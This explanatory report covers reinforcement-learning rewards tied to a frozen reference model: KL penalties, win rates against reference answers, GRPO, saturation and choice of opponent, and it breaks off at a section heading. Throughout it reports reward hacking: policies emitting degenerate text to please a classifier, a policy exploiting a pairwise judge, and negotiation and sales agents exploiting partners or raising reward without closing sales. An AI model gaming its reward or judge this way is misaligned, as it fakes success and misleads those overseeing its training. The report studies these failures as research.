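# Rewards Measured Against a Frozen Earlier Model, and How They Fail

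## Measuring a reward against a frozen earlier model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and is adjusted to make high-reward answers more likely. This stage usually follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and instruction tuning, where it learns to imitate good responses to requests. In many training runs, part of the reward depends on a frozen copy of the model, saved before reinforcement learning began. An answer may earn reward for being better than the copy's answer to the same prompt, for containing as much detail as that answer, or for staying close to what the copy would probably have written.

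The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. The frozen copy is the reference model, which papers also call the "base model" or "initial policy". In this report, an anchor is any part of a reward that depends on the reference model.

### From prompt to update

*Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loop into generation, assessment and training. The policy receives a batch of prompts and writes answers, choosing words at random according to its own probabilities, so two answers to the same prompt usually differ. The answers can then be scored by a program that checks a sum or runs code, a reward model (a separate network trained to predict which answers people prefer), or a judge (a language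 model that picks the better of two answers or gives one answer a mark). Finally, an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights, and the next round starts from the adjusted policy.

The algorithm does not use the raw reward. A score of 0.8 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one, so what counts is the advantage: how much better an answer did than one would expect for that prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard method, gets its expectation from a second network, the critic, which is typically as large as the policy itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the critic. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

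advantage of answer i = (reward of answer i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every token (word or word fragment) of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely.

If four answers have rewards 0, 0, 1 and 1, the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Rewards of 10, 10, 11 and 11 give exactly the same advantages. The policy learns only from reward differences within the group, so, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, a prompt that the policy always gets right contributes as little as one it always gets wrong. *ExTra* (2026) proves that when all rewards in the group are equal, the reward-driven part of the objective has zero gradient. If training also penalizes moving away from the reference model, only that penalty still acts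 on the policy for that prompt.

### What the reference model is, and what it is not

Besta and colleagues define the reference model as a frozen policy, typically a snapshot from after supervised fine-tuning and before any reinforcement learning. Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds that it can also be a checkpoint from a previous round of reinforcement learning, so "earlier" means earlier than the current run. The reference model has usually already learned to follow instructions and picked up habits of length, tone and format. During the run, it either writes answers for comparison or computes the probability it assigns to the policy's answers.

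Readers often confuse the reference model with the baseline, the average reward that the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise. In GRPO, the baseline is the mean reward for a group of the policy's own current answers, so it rises as the policy improves, while the frozen reference model stays the same.

The other source of confusion is the "old policy" in the formulas of PPO and GRPO. Generating answers takes a lot of compute, so these algorithms make several updates from one batch, and the policy gradually moves away from the version that generated the batch. To correct for this, the algorithm divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability under that earlier version. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced clipping, which removes the incentive to push this ratio outside the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a token in a good answer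 brings no further gain once it has become 20 percent more likely. The reference model stays fixed, but a new snapshot replaces the old policy each time the current policy generates a new batch, so clipping restrains each step but not the total distance the policy moves.

The GRPO objective in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses the group mean in the advantage, the old policy in the denominator of the clipped ratio, and the reference model in a separate penalty at the end.

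### Three kinds of anchor

Write x for the prompt, y for the policy's answer and y_ref for the reference model's answer to the same prompt. The most direct anchor is a win over the reference answer:

win reward = 1 if the judge prefers y to y_ref, otherwise 0

Averaged over many prompts, this is the policy's win rate against the reference model.

A second anchor concerns detail. Let S(y) be the number of supported claims in an answer, that is, single factual statements that retrieved evidence confirms. One simple way to set this count against a baseline count is

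count reward = the smaller of 1 and S(y) / S(y_ref)

so that an answer earns full marks by being at least as informative as the reference model's, and loses marks by saying less.

The third anchor, the KL penalty, needs no reference answer at all. It looks up how probable the policy's own answer is under each of the two models:

penalized reward = r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Here r is whatever other reward the training uses, π and π_ref are the probabilities under the policy and the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which measures how much they differ, in units called nats.

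Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of the chemist Dorothy Hodgkin. The reference model's answer contains 8 supported claims. The policy writes four answers, A to D. Each answer's total reward is its win reward plus its count reward, minus a KL penalty with β = 0.1. The numbers are invented.

| Answer | Win reward | Supported claims | Count reward | Log ratio (nats) | KL penalty | Total | Advantage |
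|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 | 1.00 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 1.60 | +0.71 |
| B | 1 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1.90 | +1.25 |
| C | 0 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.89 |
| D | 0 | 4 | 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.10 | 0.60 | −1.07 |

Answer A is the most informative of the four but does not rank first. The count reward is capped at the reference model's level, so A's four extra facts add no reward. A also receives a penalty of 0.4 because it is about 55 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. Answer D gets a small bonus because it is more probable under the reference model than under the policy. Single answers can have a negative log ratio, although the true average over the policy's answers cannot be negative. The table includes the penalty in the reward, as PPO-based training does, while GRPO usually keeps it as a separate term in the objective. *A First-Principles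 Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference in placement only.

The example also shows that some anchors have no effect in a group-based method. If the developers had rewarded the plain difference, S(y) − 8, the four answers would have scored 4, 0, −2 and −4. Subtracting the group mean gives +4.5, +0.5, −1.5 and −3.5, the same values that the raw counts 12, 8, 6 and 4 would give. Any amount added to or subtracted from the reward of every answer to a prompt cancels in this step, so a comparison with a fixed reference answer needs a threshold or a cap for the reference model to have any influence. The win reward has a threshold, but it too would have canceled if all four answers had won. The KL penalty does not cancel, because the log ratio differs from answer to answer.

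### Why developers anchor

Absolute scores for open-ended writing are hard to get right, which is one reason not to score each answer on its own, though that would be simpler. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, at first asked people to rate texts from 1 to 10. Two good raters would often use the scale differently, many scores could bunch at values such as 7 and 8, and ratings tended to drift during training as people got used to the policy's changing output. The researchers switched to asking which of four texts was best, and experiments on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as numerical ratings. Comparisons are also noisy. The researchers themselves picked the same text only about 60 percent of the time, against 25 percent for random guessing. These raters were all human, and a language-model judge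 may not share their problems to the same degree.

Reward models have a similar problem. They learn from comparisons, through a loss that depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so the zero point is a convention. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set it so that the "reference summaries" in its data, which were written by Reddit users and not by a reference model, averaged 0. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), did the same with demonstrations by its labelers. A reward of 2.3 on such a scale has no plain meaning, whereas a win over the reference answer means that the judge preferred the new answer to what the developers already had.

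The reward model is also accurate, at best, only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues give this as one purpose of their KL penalty. Without the penalty, their policy for continuing passages from novels, rewarded by a sentiment classifier trained on Amazon reviews, produced strings like "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier had been trained to tell happy reviews from unhappy ones, and nothing in that training led it to penalize nonsense. The penalty mattered even more in the experiments with human raters, who judged only the style of a continuation. Ziegler and colleagues relied on the KL term to keep the text coherent and on topic.

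A coding error in the same project showed that the term kept the text fluent but did nothing to control its content. The error reversed the reward overnight while leaving the pull toward natural language in place. The instructions had told raters to mark sexually explicit text very low, so the reversed reward favored it, and by morning the model wrote fluent, explicit text whatever the starting point.

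Developers also want to know that training has not made the model worse. Ziegler and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training to see how often the policy beat the initial model. In their final tests, people preferred the trained model's continuations 88 percent of the time for positive sentiment and 86 percent for vivid description. The InstructGPT paper reported win rates against a supervised model with 175 billion parameters. Neither paper used the win rate as a reward. When the same comparison becomes a reward, the policy trains on it directly, so a high win rate is weaker evidence of general improvement.

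Lambert's textbook describes work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL divergence between the initial and trained models, measured on the new task, closely tracked the loss of older skills (R² = 0.96). This correlation does not establish that penalizing the divergence would preserve those skills. InstructGPT was trained with a KL penalty, but its performance still fell on public language benchmarks, so its developers mixed pretraining text back into the training to repair the loss.

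### Where the practice comes from

The KL penalty is the oldest of these anchors in language-model training. It came from control theory and was applied to music before language. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a network to write melodies that obeyed rules of music theory, and penalized divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. The paper used the same method to generate molecules. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) applied it to chatbots, with rewards drawn from signs in people's replies such as sentiment and the length of the conversation. Later that year Ziegler and colleagues applied it to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model. They adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at a chosen value, 10 nats for the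 sentiment task and 6 for the description task. Stiennon and colleagues used a model already fine-tuned on summaries as the reference. They used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model had seen. InstructGPT applied the method to general instruction-following in 2022, with a penalty at every token. According to Lambert, most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still used a KL penalty in 2026.

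Tying a reward to a frozen model raises three questions. First, as the policy improves and the reference model stays the same, when do wins and claim counts stop carrying any signal? Second, how do the reference model's mistakes and tendencies affect the reward? Third, when a policy does well on every anchor, has anchoring prevented unintended changes in its behavior or only hidden them?

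## Rewarding answers that beat the earlier model's, and when wins stop teaching

How much a policy can learn from a win reward depends on how often it already wins, and a frozen opponent becomes easier to beat as training goes on.

### From two answers to one number

Developers can sample the reference answer live or store it in advance. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, drew one answer from the policy and one from the original model each time a prompt came up. Live sampling requires running a second model throughout training, and it makes the reward noisier, since the same policy answer may beat one draw and lose to the next. A stored answer needs to be generated only once, before training starts. Developers can also select it, for instance by sampling many answers and keeping the best. But the policy's answers are then compared with the same text every time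 the prompt returns, so the policy may learn to beat that text in particular.

The comparison then has to become a number. A judge that only names a winner leads to the 0/1 win reward, while one that gives a probability, say 0.7 that the policy's answer is better, yields 0.7. A reward model that scores answers one at a time can also supply a win probability, if developers pass the difference between its two scores through the sigmoid function:

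win probability = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = score of y − score of y_ref

Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. This formula is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual assumption behind reward models that learn from pairwise comparisons.

How ties are counted affects what a win rate means. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) counts a tie as half a win. Language-model judges often favor the answer in a particular position, first or second, so *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) runs each evaluation in both orders and records a tie when the verdicts conflict. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project from the same group, uses a harsher rule. An answer earns +1 if it wins every vote and −1 otherwise, so a tie counts as a loss.

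### Pairwise-RL and the flattening sigmoid

Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance built Pairwise-RL, a training method based on the win reward, in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025). They sampled several answers to each training prompt from the model after supervised fine-tuning and stored the one that a reward model scored highest. They call this answer the "ground truth", although it comes from the model itself. During training, a yes-or-no judge compares each new answer with the stored one in both orders, and the policy's reward is the average of the two win probabilities. If the two answers are identical, the average is exactly 0.5, however strongly the judge favors one position.

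PPO's critic, the network that predicts the expected reward, complicates this design because a win probability depends on the stored answer, which the policy never sees. Xu and colleagues tried critics with and without access to the stored answer, and the one with access gave better results in five of six test areas.

The sigmoid is steep in the middle and nearly flat at the ends. Its slope is p(1 − p), where p is the win probability, so it falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.01 at 0.99. If four answers score 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5 points above the stored one, their rewards range from 0.50 to 0.82. If the policy improves until its answers lead by 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 points, the gaps between the scores are the same, but the rewards range only from 0.982 to 0.996.

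Xu and colleagues see this effect as a benefit because it weights prompts automatically. Updates are small on prompts where the policy already wins by a wide margin and large on prompts where it and the earlier model are closely matched. They argue that this keeps the policy from over-optimizing on prompts it has mastered and so lowers the risk of reward hacking. In an appendix, they add that smaller advantages tighten an upper bound on how far a single update can move the policy.

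The argument holds for PPO, whose advantages in this design shrink along with the rewards. GRPO would undo the flattening because it divides by the group's standard deviation. The four rewards between 0.982 and 0.996 would become advantages of −1.53, −0.20, +0.62 and +1.11, as large as those of any other group. The division would also enlarge any noise in the judge's probabilities by the same factor.

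On an in-house model with 70 billion parameters, Pairwise-RL scored 52.3 overall on internal tests, against 50.9 for ordinary PPO. Results on public benchmarks were mixed, with Pairwise-RL scoring 3 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 1.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. Xu and colleagues credit the gains in reasoning mainly to reduced reward hacking. They report seeing no such hacking even with β at only 0.001, when the policy could move far from the reference model. However, their comparison changed both the reward model and the shape of the reward, so the flattening may have contributed a lot or very little.

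### What a given win rate costs

A policy identical to the reference model wins half its comparisons, because the two answers are interchangeable draws from the same distribution. Best-of-n sampling can raise the win rate without any training. For each prompt, it samples n answers from the reference model and returns the one the judge ranks best. Suppose that answer is then compared with one fresh answer from the reference model. Each of the n + 1 answers is equally likely to be the best, so the fresh answer wins with probability 1/(n + 1) and best-of-n sampling wins n/(n + 1) of the time. This assumes that no two answers tie and that the same judge does the picking and the comparing.

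Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. Many earlier papers had used this expression as the exact value.

| n | Win rate against the reference model | KL divergence, at most (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 |
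| 16 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.6 |

The bound is close to the true divergence for long answers, where the same text rarely comes up twice, but it can be far off when few answers are possible. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a prompt with two equally likely answers, one better than the other. The true divergence in this case stays below ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The win rate also cannot pass 75 percent, with ties counted as half, because half of the fresh answers are already the better one.

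A policy can reach a 99 percent win rate by always writing what the reference model would have written in the best of a hundred attempts. This moves it at most 3.6 nats from the reference model, whereas Ziegler and colleagues let their policy move 10 nats in the sentiment task. A policy can therefore earn nearly all of the available win reward while it is still fairly close to where it started.

The same trade-off appears in the general theory of learning from comparisons. Azar and colleagues proposed an objective called ΨPO, which *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) writes in essentially this form:

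maximize: average of Ψ(probability that y beats y′) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, y′ comes from an opponent, and Ψ is any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, the optimum is the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds. If Ψ leaves the probability unchanged, the result is Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which maximizes the win rate minus a KL penalty. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that IPO does not need the Bradley–Terry assumption. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) stresses that the source of the opponent's answers and the reference model in the penalty have separate roles. Developers can therefore replace one and keep the other.

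The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e to the power (average Ψ / β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With plain win probabilities, the exponent lies between 0 and 1/β, which limits how strongly training can favor one answer over another. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the penalty restrains the policy less and less as a win approaches certainty.

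*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses a reward for which this best policy is easy to calculate. It samples a set of reference-model answers to each prompt, scores them with a reward model, and stores the scores. A new answer's reward is its quantile, the share of stored answers that score no higher. An answer that outscores 9 of 10 stored answers gets 0.9, whatever the raw scores. The quantile estimates the answer's chance of beating a random reference answer from many comparisons, whereas an ordinary win reward uses one. *InfAlign* (2024) uses a similar calibrated reward to maximize the win rate of models that take an extra step when answering, such as sampling several answers and keeping one.

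The reference model's answers have quantiles spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the rescaling constant of the best policy is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1). Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if the raw scores were used instead, and they followed a bell curve with β at 0.1, a usable estimate of the constant would take about 10^40 samples. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9 to 32.7 percent. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, reached 30.2 percent.

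Given this constant, the best policy wins about 1 − β of its comparisons with the reference model when β is small. At β = 0.1 it wins 90 percent and has moved 1.30 nats from the reference. Best-of-9 sampling also wins 90 percent, at no more than 1.31 nats, so picking the best of several samples is almost as efficient as any policy can be. Beirami and colleagues report that Gui and colleagues, whose BoNBoN method trains a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, also found a small gap between best-of-n and the best policy when every individual answer is very unlikely. At β = 0.001, the value in Pairwise-RL, the formula gives a 99.9 percent win rate against ordinary reference answers, so a penalty that weak does little to keep a win reward from saturating.

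All these figures assume one consistent judge. When a reward model picks the answer and a different judge compares it with the earlier model's, a larger n can lower the win rate, because the top-scoring answer is increasingly likely to be one that the reward model has overrated. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n sampling with a well-chosen n is optimal for win rate if the reward model seldom misranks typical pairs of answers, but that it remains open to reward hacking when n is too large. Xu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when choosing their stored answers. The trained policy's overall score rose from 40.7 with the best of 5 samples to 41.7 with the best of 30, then fell to 41.2 with the best of 50. They attribute the drop to unreliable scores at the top of the reward model's range, although a half-point difference is weak evidence.

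Trained policies can also fall well short of the theoretical optimum. Zhang and Ranganath prove that win rate, in a slightly generalized form, is the only way to evaluate a model that respects both the preferences in comparison data and how often the model writes each answer. But when they optimized win rate directly, using PPO on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the trained policy beat the starting model between 34 and 70 percent of the time depending on the settings, and in many settings it ended up worse than it began. Training with the exact judge used in the final evaluation brought no consistent improvement, and the training loss predicted the final win rate better than the choice of objective did. If a policy is stuck at 60 percent because it was poorly optimized, it has not saturated its reward, and a new opponent will not help.

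Zhang and Ranganath also derive the expected win rate from the simpler method of fine-tuning on the preferred answer in each pair. It is 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the starting model's answers, of each answer's average chance of winning. With a consistent judge and no ties, that variance is 1/12, so the expected win rate is two thirds, the same as for best-of-2 sampling. If the judge finds all the starting model's answers equally good, the variance is zero and the model gains nothing from the fine-tuning.

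### When every answer wins

Let p be the probability that the policy's answer to a given prompt wins. A 0/1 reward then has variance p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when p is one half and falls to zero at either end. In a group-based method such as GRPO, a group of G answers gives no reward signal if all of them win, which happens with probability p^G, or if all of them lose:

chance of a silent group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

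| Win probability p | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Larger groups help at a win probability of 0.9 but do little at 0.99, where four times the computation still leaves 85 percent of groups without a training signal. Some developers discard these groups and keep sampling until the batch is full, but this also comes to require a lot of computation. Jia and colleagues did this in the Writing-Zero project while training their judge, which was rewarded for agreeing with known preferences. The share of discarded prompts rose above 95 percent, and they had to stop before the judge's accuracy had clearly leveled off.

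Near saturation, the groups that still give a signal give a less reliable one. When three answers win and one loses, GRPO assigns an advantage of +0.58 to each winner and −1.73 to the loser, so the update depends heavily on a single verdict. Suppose the policy's answers deserve to win 99.5 percent of the time, and the judge gets 2 percent of comparisons wrong. The judge will then record a loss in about 2.5 percent of comparisons, and four out of five of those losses will be mistakes.

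When every answer in a group wins, the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference model until some answers lose again. If the penalty is weak, this pull is slight, and training on the prompt nearly stops.

The average win rate can conceal all of this. If the policy always wins on half the prompts and always loses on the other half, the average is 50 percent and every group is silent. More generally, with p̄ as the average win rate:

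average variance within prompts = p̄(1 − p̄) − variance of p across prompts

The more the prompts differ in difficulty, the less the policy can learn at a given average win rate. To detect saturation, developers need to track the share of silent groups or the win rate on each prompt.

The formula is symmetrical, so a reference model far stronger than the policy fails in the same way as one far weaker. At a win probability of 0.01, 96 percent of groups of four contain only losses. Even the starting model's own answers can be too strong an opponent if developers select them carefully. Under the no-ties assumption, an untrained policy beats the best of 30 stored samples once in 31 attempts, and 88 percent of its groups of four would lose every comparison. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by rewarding win probabilities, which still differ slightly between losing answers.

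### Goal or guardrail

Whether saturation is a problem depends on the purpose of the win reward. If the reward is meant to improve the answers, saturation ends learning while there may still be a lot to improve. If another reward is the main training signal and the win reward only guards against a loss of quality, as in the factuality reward of Chen and colleagues, saturation is intended.

Suppose four answers earn 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for accuracy, and each answer that beats the earlier model's gets 1 extra point. If all four win, the extra point cancels, and GRPO's advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 depend on accuracy alone. If only the most accurate answer loses, its total stays at 0.9 while the others rise to 1.6, 1.7 and 1.8, and its advantage drops from +1.34 to −1.70. The win reward therefore has no effect until an answer loses to the earlier model's, when it outweighs the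 differences in accuracy.

As a guardrail, though, the win reward is stricter than necessary at first and looser later. An answer exactly as good as the reference answer wins only half the time, unless the judge can declare ties and the developers count them as wins. Early in training, the reward therefore penalizes many answers that are no worse than before. Later, the policy improves beyond the reference model, but the standard stays at the reference model's level. If the policy then fell from the level of a best-of-100 answer to that of a best-of-16 answer, its win rate would drop by only 5 points, and most groups of four answers would still contain no losses.

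### Changing the opponent

When the win reward is the goal, the obvious remedy is a stronger opponent. AlpacaEval, an automatic leaderboard that ranks models by their win rate against a baseline, had to make this change once the leading models were winning more than 90% of comparisons against its first baseline, OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The second version replaced it with GPT-4 Turbo.

Replacing the opponent on a leaderboard means that old and new scores can't be compared. In a training run, it also means generating new reference answers for every prompt and losing the fixed standard. If the new opponent is a recent copy of the policy, it will have any faults the policy has picked up in the meantime, and the policy will be rewarded for beating answers that share them.

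Xu and colleagues recommend a strong opponent from the start, so that the policy has room to go from losing to winning. They also found that storing the worst of five samples for each prompt produced a slightly better final model than storing one random sample (40.1 against 39.2 overall). They attribute the gain to consistency. The quality of single samples varies from prompt to prompt, they argue, so the same win probability means different things on different prompts.

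Zhang and Ranganath prove that the same policy maximizes the win rate against every possible opponent if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty. The choice of opponent then affects only how much signal the policy receives during training. This guarantee fails if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

Another option is to take the opponent from the policy's own current answers. Jia and colleagues, in the Writing-Zero project, first considered reusing a good answer from an earlier round, but rejected the idea because an improving policy soon surpasses such an answer. In their method, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), the policy writes a group of answers, the algorithm picks one at random, and the judge compares the group with it. Winners get an advantage of +1 and the rest get −1. The opponent improves along with the policy, so a typical answer always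 has roughly even odds of winning. Some groups still have lopsided results because the random pick was unusually good or bad, and the algorithm discards them. It discards a group of 16 when 13 or more verdicts are the same.

BRPO raised a pretrained 32-billion-parameter model's score on the team's own writing test from 1.23 to 3.84, without any supervised fine-tuning. The same model trained with GRPO and a conventional reward model reached 2.83. Its answers began to degenerate into gibberish early in training, and they contained about seven times as much text explaining how well they met the request. Even so, it scored higher than the BRPO model on WritingBench, a public benchmark (8.87 against 8.29). In a separate test that started from a fine-tuned model, human evaluators preferred the BRPO version in 28 cases and the conventional one in 18, with 120 ties. The two methods also used different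 judges and algorithms, so these results do not show how much the choice of opponent mattered.

BRPO also needs fewer comparisons. With one opponent, it takes 15 comparisons to score 16 answers, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. The team later combined the scheme with a judge that writes its own criteria for each pair of answers. With the starting model and training data held fixed, Jia and colleagues report an average of 71.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for a conventional reward model.

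However, this kind of reward no longer measures the policy against a fixed standard. About half the answers win in every round, whether the policy is getting better or worse. If all its answers slowly get worse together, the reward doesn't reveal the decline, because it no longer compares them with the earlier model's. Only the KL penalty still uses that model.

Ranking all the answers in a group against each other removes the opponent. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the answer with the highest reward-model score an advantage of +2 and the one with the lowest −2, and spaces the others evenly in between. Four answers get +2, +0.67, −0.67 and −2, whether their scores differ by whole points or by hundredths. In a test on summarizing Reddit posts with an 8-billion-parameter model, GOPO matched GRPO's final validation reward by step 100. A language-model judge preferred GOPO's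 summaries at that step to those of the finished GRPO model 52 percent of the time, so the gain was more in speed than in quality.

The drawback is noisier updates. By the formula that Choi and colleagues derive, the random part of each update has an expected squared size 1.7 times that of GRPO for groups of 8, and the KL divergence climbs faster. Ranking can also give clearly different advantages to two answers that the reward model scores almost equally, and it gives the best answer an advantage of +2 even in a bad group.

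### Training against a partner that stands still

In self-play, the opponent is the policy itself or a second model that trains at the same time. Zhang and Ranganath describe a family of such games, in which the opponent maximizes its own win rate. Two copies of one policy always beat each other 50 percent of the time on average, so the win rate no longer measures progress. The policy can still keep learning as long as its answers differ in quality.

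*IB-RL* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested training against a frozen conversation partner in negotiation and telephone sales. The reward came from the outcome of the conversation, so the parallel with comparing two answers is only partial. In the negotiation task, two agents divide up books, hats and balls. Each has private values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in agreement for 9-billion-parameter policies. The last row is the average of two agents that trained together.

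| Partner during training | With the training partner | With GLM-5.2 | With DeepSeek V4 Pro | With a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.6 | 56.3 |
| Frozen DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4 | 88.4 | 86.4 | 46.2 |
| A second agent in training | 97.4 | 93.9 | 95.6 | 71.3 |

The policy that trained with a frozen Qwen model lost 30 points when paired with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Wang and colleagues conclude that such policies learn to exploit the regularities of one partner. The policy in the second row supports this conclusion less clearly, because it did slightly better with GLM-5.2, which was new to it, than with its training partner, and failed only with a copy of itself. The copy was a hard test for all the agents, as those that trained together also lost 26 points on it.

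Training with more frozen partners did not solve the problem. In the sales task, an agent tries to persuade a customer to accept a follow-up contact. An agent trained with three different frozen models succeeded at least once in three calls with 64.2 percent of new customers. Agents trained with a single frozen partner reached 78.8 and 84.6 percent, and the agent whose partner was also learning reached 89.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that lessons from the different partners interfered with one another.

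Training both sides is more complicated. Wang and colleagues kept a pool of old checkpoints as occasional opponents and updated the two sides at different rates. Without these measures, the sales agent's reward collapsed after about 25 rounds, and its calls became repetitive templates. When both sides shared one reward, they learned habits that raised the reward without closing sales, and success with new customers fell to 38 percent.

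Wang and colleagues also tracked their sales agents' success rates against one fixed customer simulator. The agent trained with a frozen partner improved and then leveled off. The jointly trained agent improved at first and then declined, though it later did better with new customers. A developer who watched only the fixed simulator would have mistaken the decline for a loss of skill.

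## How the earlier model's errors and habits distort the comparison

A win reward depends on both the policy's answer and the earlier model's reference answer, but training changes only the policy's. If the reference answer to a prompt contains an error, the same policy answer gets a higher reward than it would without that error.

Suppose the policy writes a correct but incomplete answer to each of three prompts, and a reward model gives all three a score of 1. The reference model answered the first prompt well, got the second wrong and needlessly refused the third. The sigmoid function turns the score differences into win probabilities (the scores are invented):

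| Reference answer | Policy's score | Reference score | Win probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and complete | 1 | 2 | 0.27 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |
| Refusal | 1 | −3 | 0.98 |

The average win probability is 0.71, but the policy will probably lose on the only prompt that the reference model answered well. The policy's same three answers would have averaged 0.27 if all the reference answers had been good. A high win rate may therefore mean only that the reference model often failed.

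GRPO cancels any uniform shift in rewards, so a bad reference answer distorts training by lowering the score an answer needs to win. Suppose four answers to one prompt score 2 (complete), 1 (incomplete), 0 (minor error) and −1 (serious error). Against a reference answer that scores 1.5, only the complete answer wins, with an advantage of +1.73. Against a flawed reference answer that scores −0.5, the first three win and get +0.58 each, so the answer with the minor error is reinforced as much as the complete one. If the reference model refused, all four win and their advantages are all zero, as in saturation.

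### Less wrong still wins

An answer can be better than another and still be far from good enough, even when experts are the judges. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analyzed 26,804 choices by more than 736 clinicians between pairs of model-written medical answers. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2, with negative ratings for misleading or unsafe content. The model they preferred most, GPT-OSS 120B, received negative ratings 18.0 percent of the time for harmlessness and 18.4 percent for accuracy. Llama 3.3 70B ranked near the bottom in preference, but its rates were 6.8 percent for harmlessness and 0 percent for accuracy. The models faced different mixes of cases, so these figures cannot be used to rank them by safety. In a substantial share of comparisons, though, the chosen answer was no safer than the rejected one.

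No model was trained on those choices, but a preliminary experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) did turn comparisons into a reward. A language-model judge saw two of the policy's solutions to a problem, and the one it picked received a reward of 1. The policy learned to exploit the judge faster than it did when the judge assessed each solution on its own, because the judge's choices depended partly on things other than correctness.

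One remedy is to check each answer against an absolute standard as well. In Jia and colleagues' Open Rubric System, a judge compares each answer with an opponent's on a list of weighted criteria, scoring each from −2 to +2. Separate verifiers check the answer alone, for instance its format or final result, and a failure can lower its score or block its reward. This keeps a wrong answer from being rewarded just because the opponent's was worse.

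Such checks also make mistakes. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gave judges the correct answer to a reasoning problem and asked whether a model's solution matched it. The best judge was right in 95.9 percent of standard cases and 87.9 percent of cases chosen because other judges had disagreed about them. Larger models tended to err by accepting wrong solutions. And much open-ended writing has no correct answer to check against.

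Without another answer to compare against, a judge can still give absolute scores, but they may be too coarse to separate similar answers. The judge in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) used only about 20 different scores and tied 67 percent of pairs. When asked to compare tied answers directly, it nearly always named a winner, and it was right 78.5 percent of the time. This is a reason to keep the comparison and use the absolute score to set a minimum standard.

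### Errors that both models share

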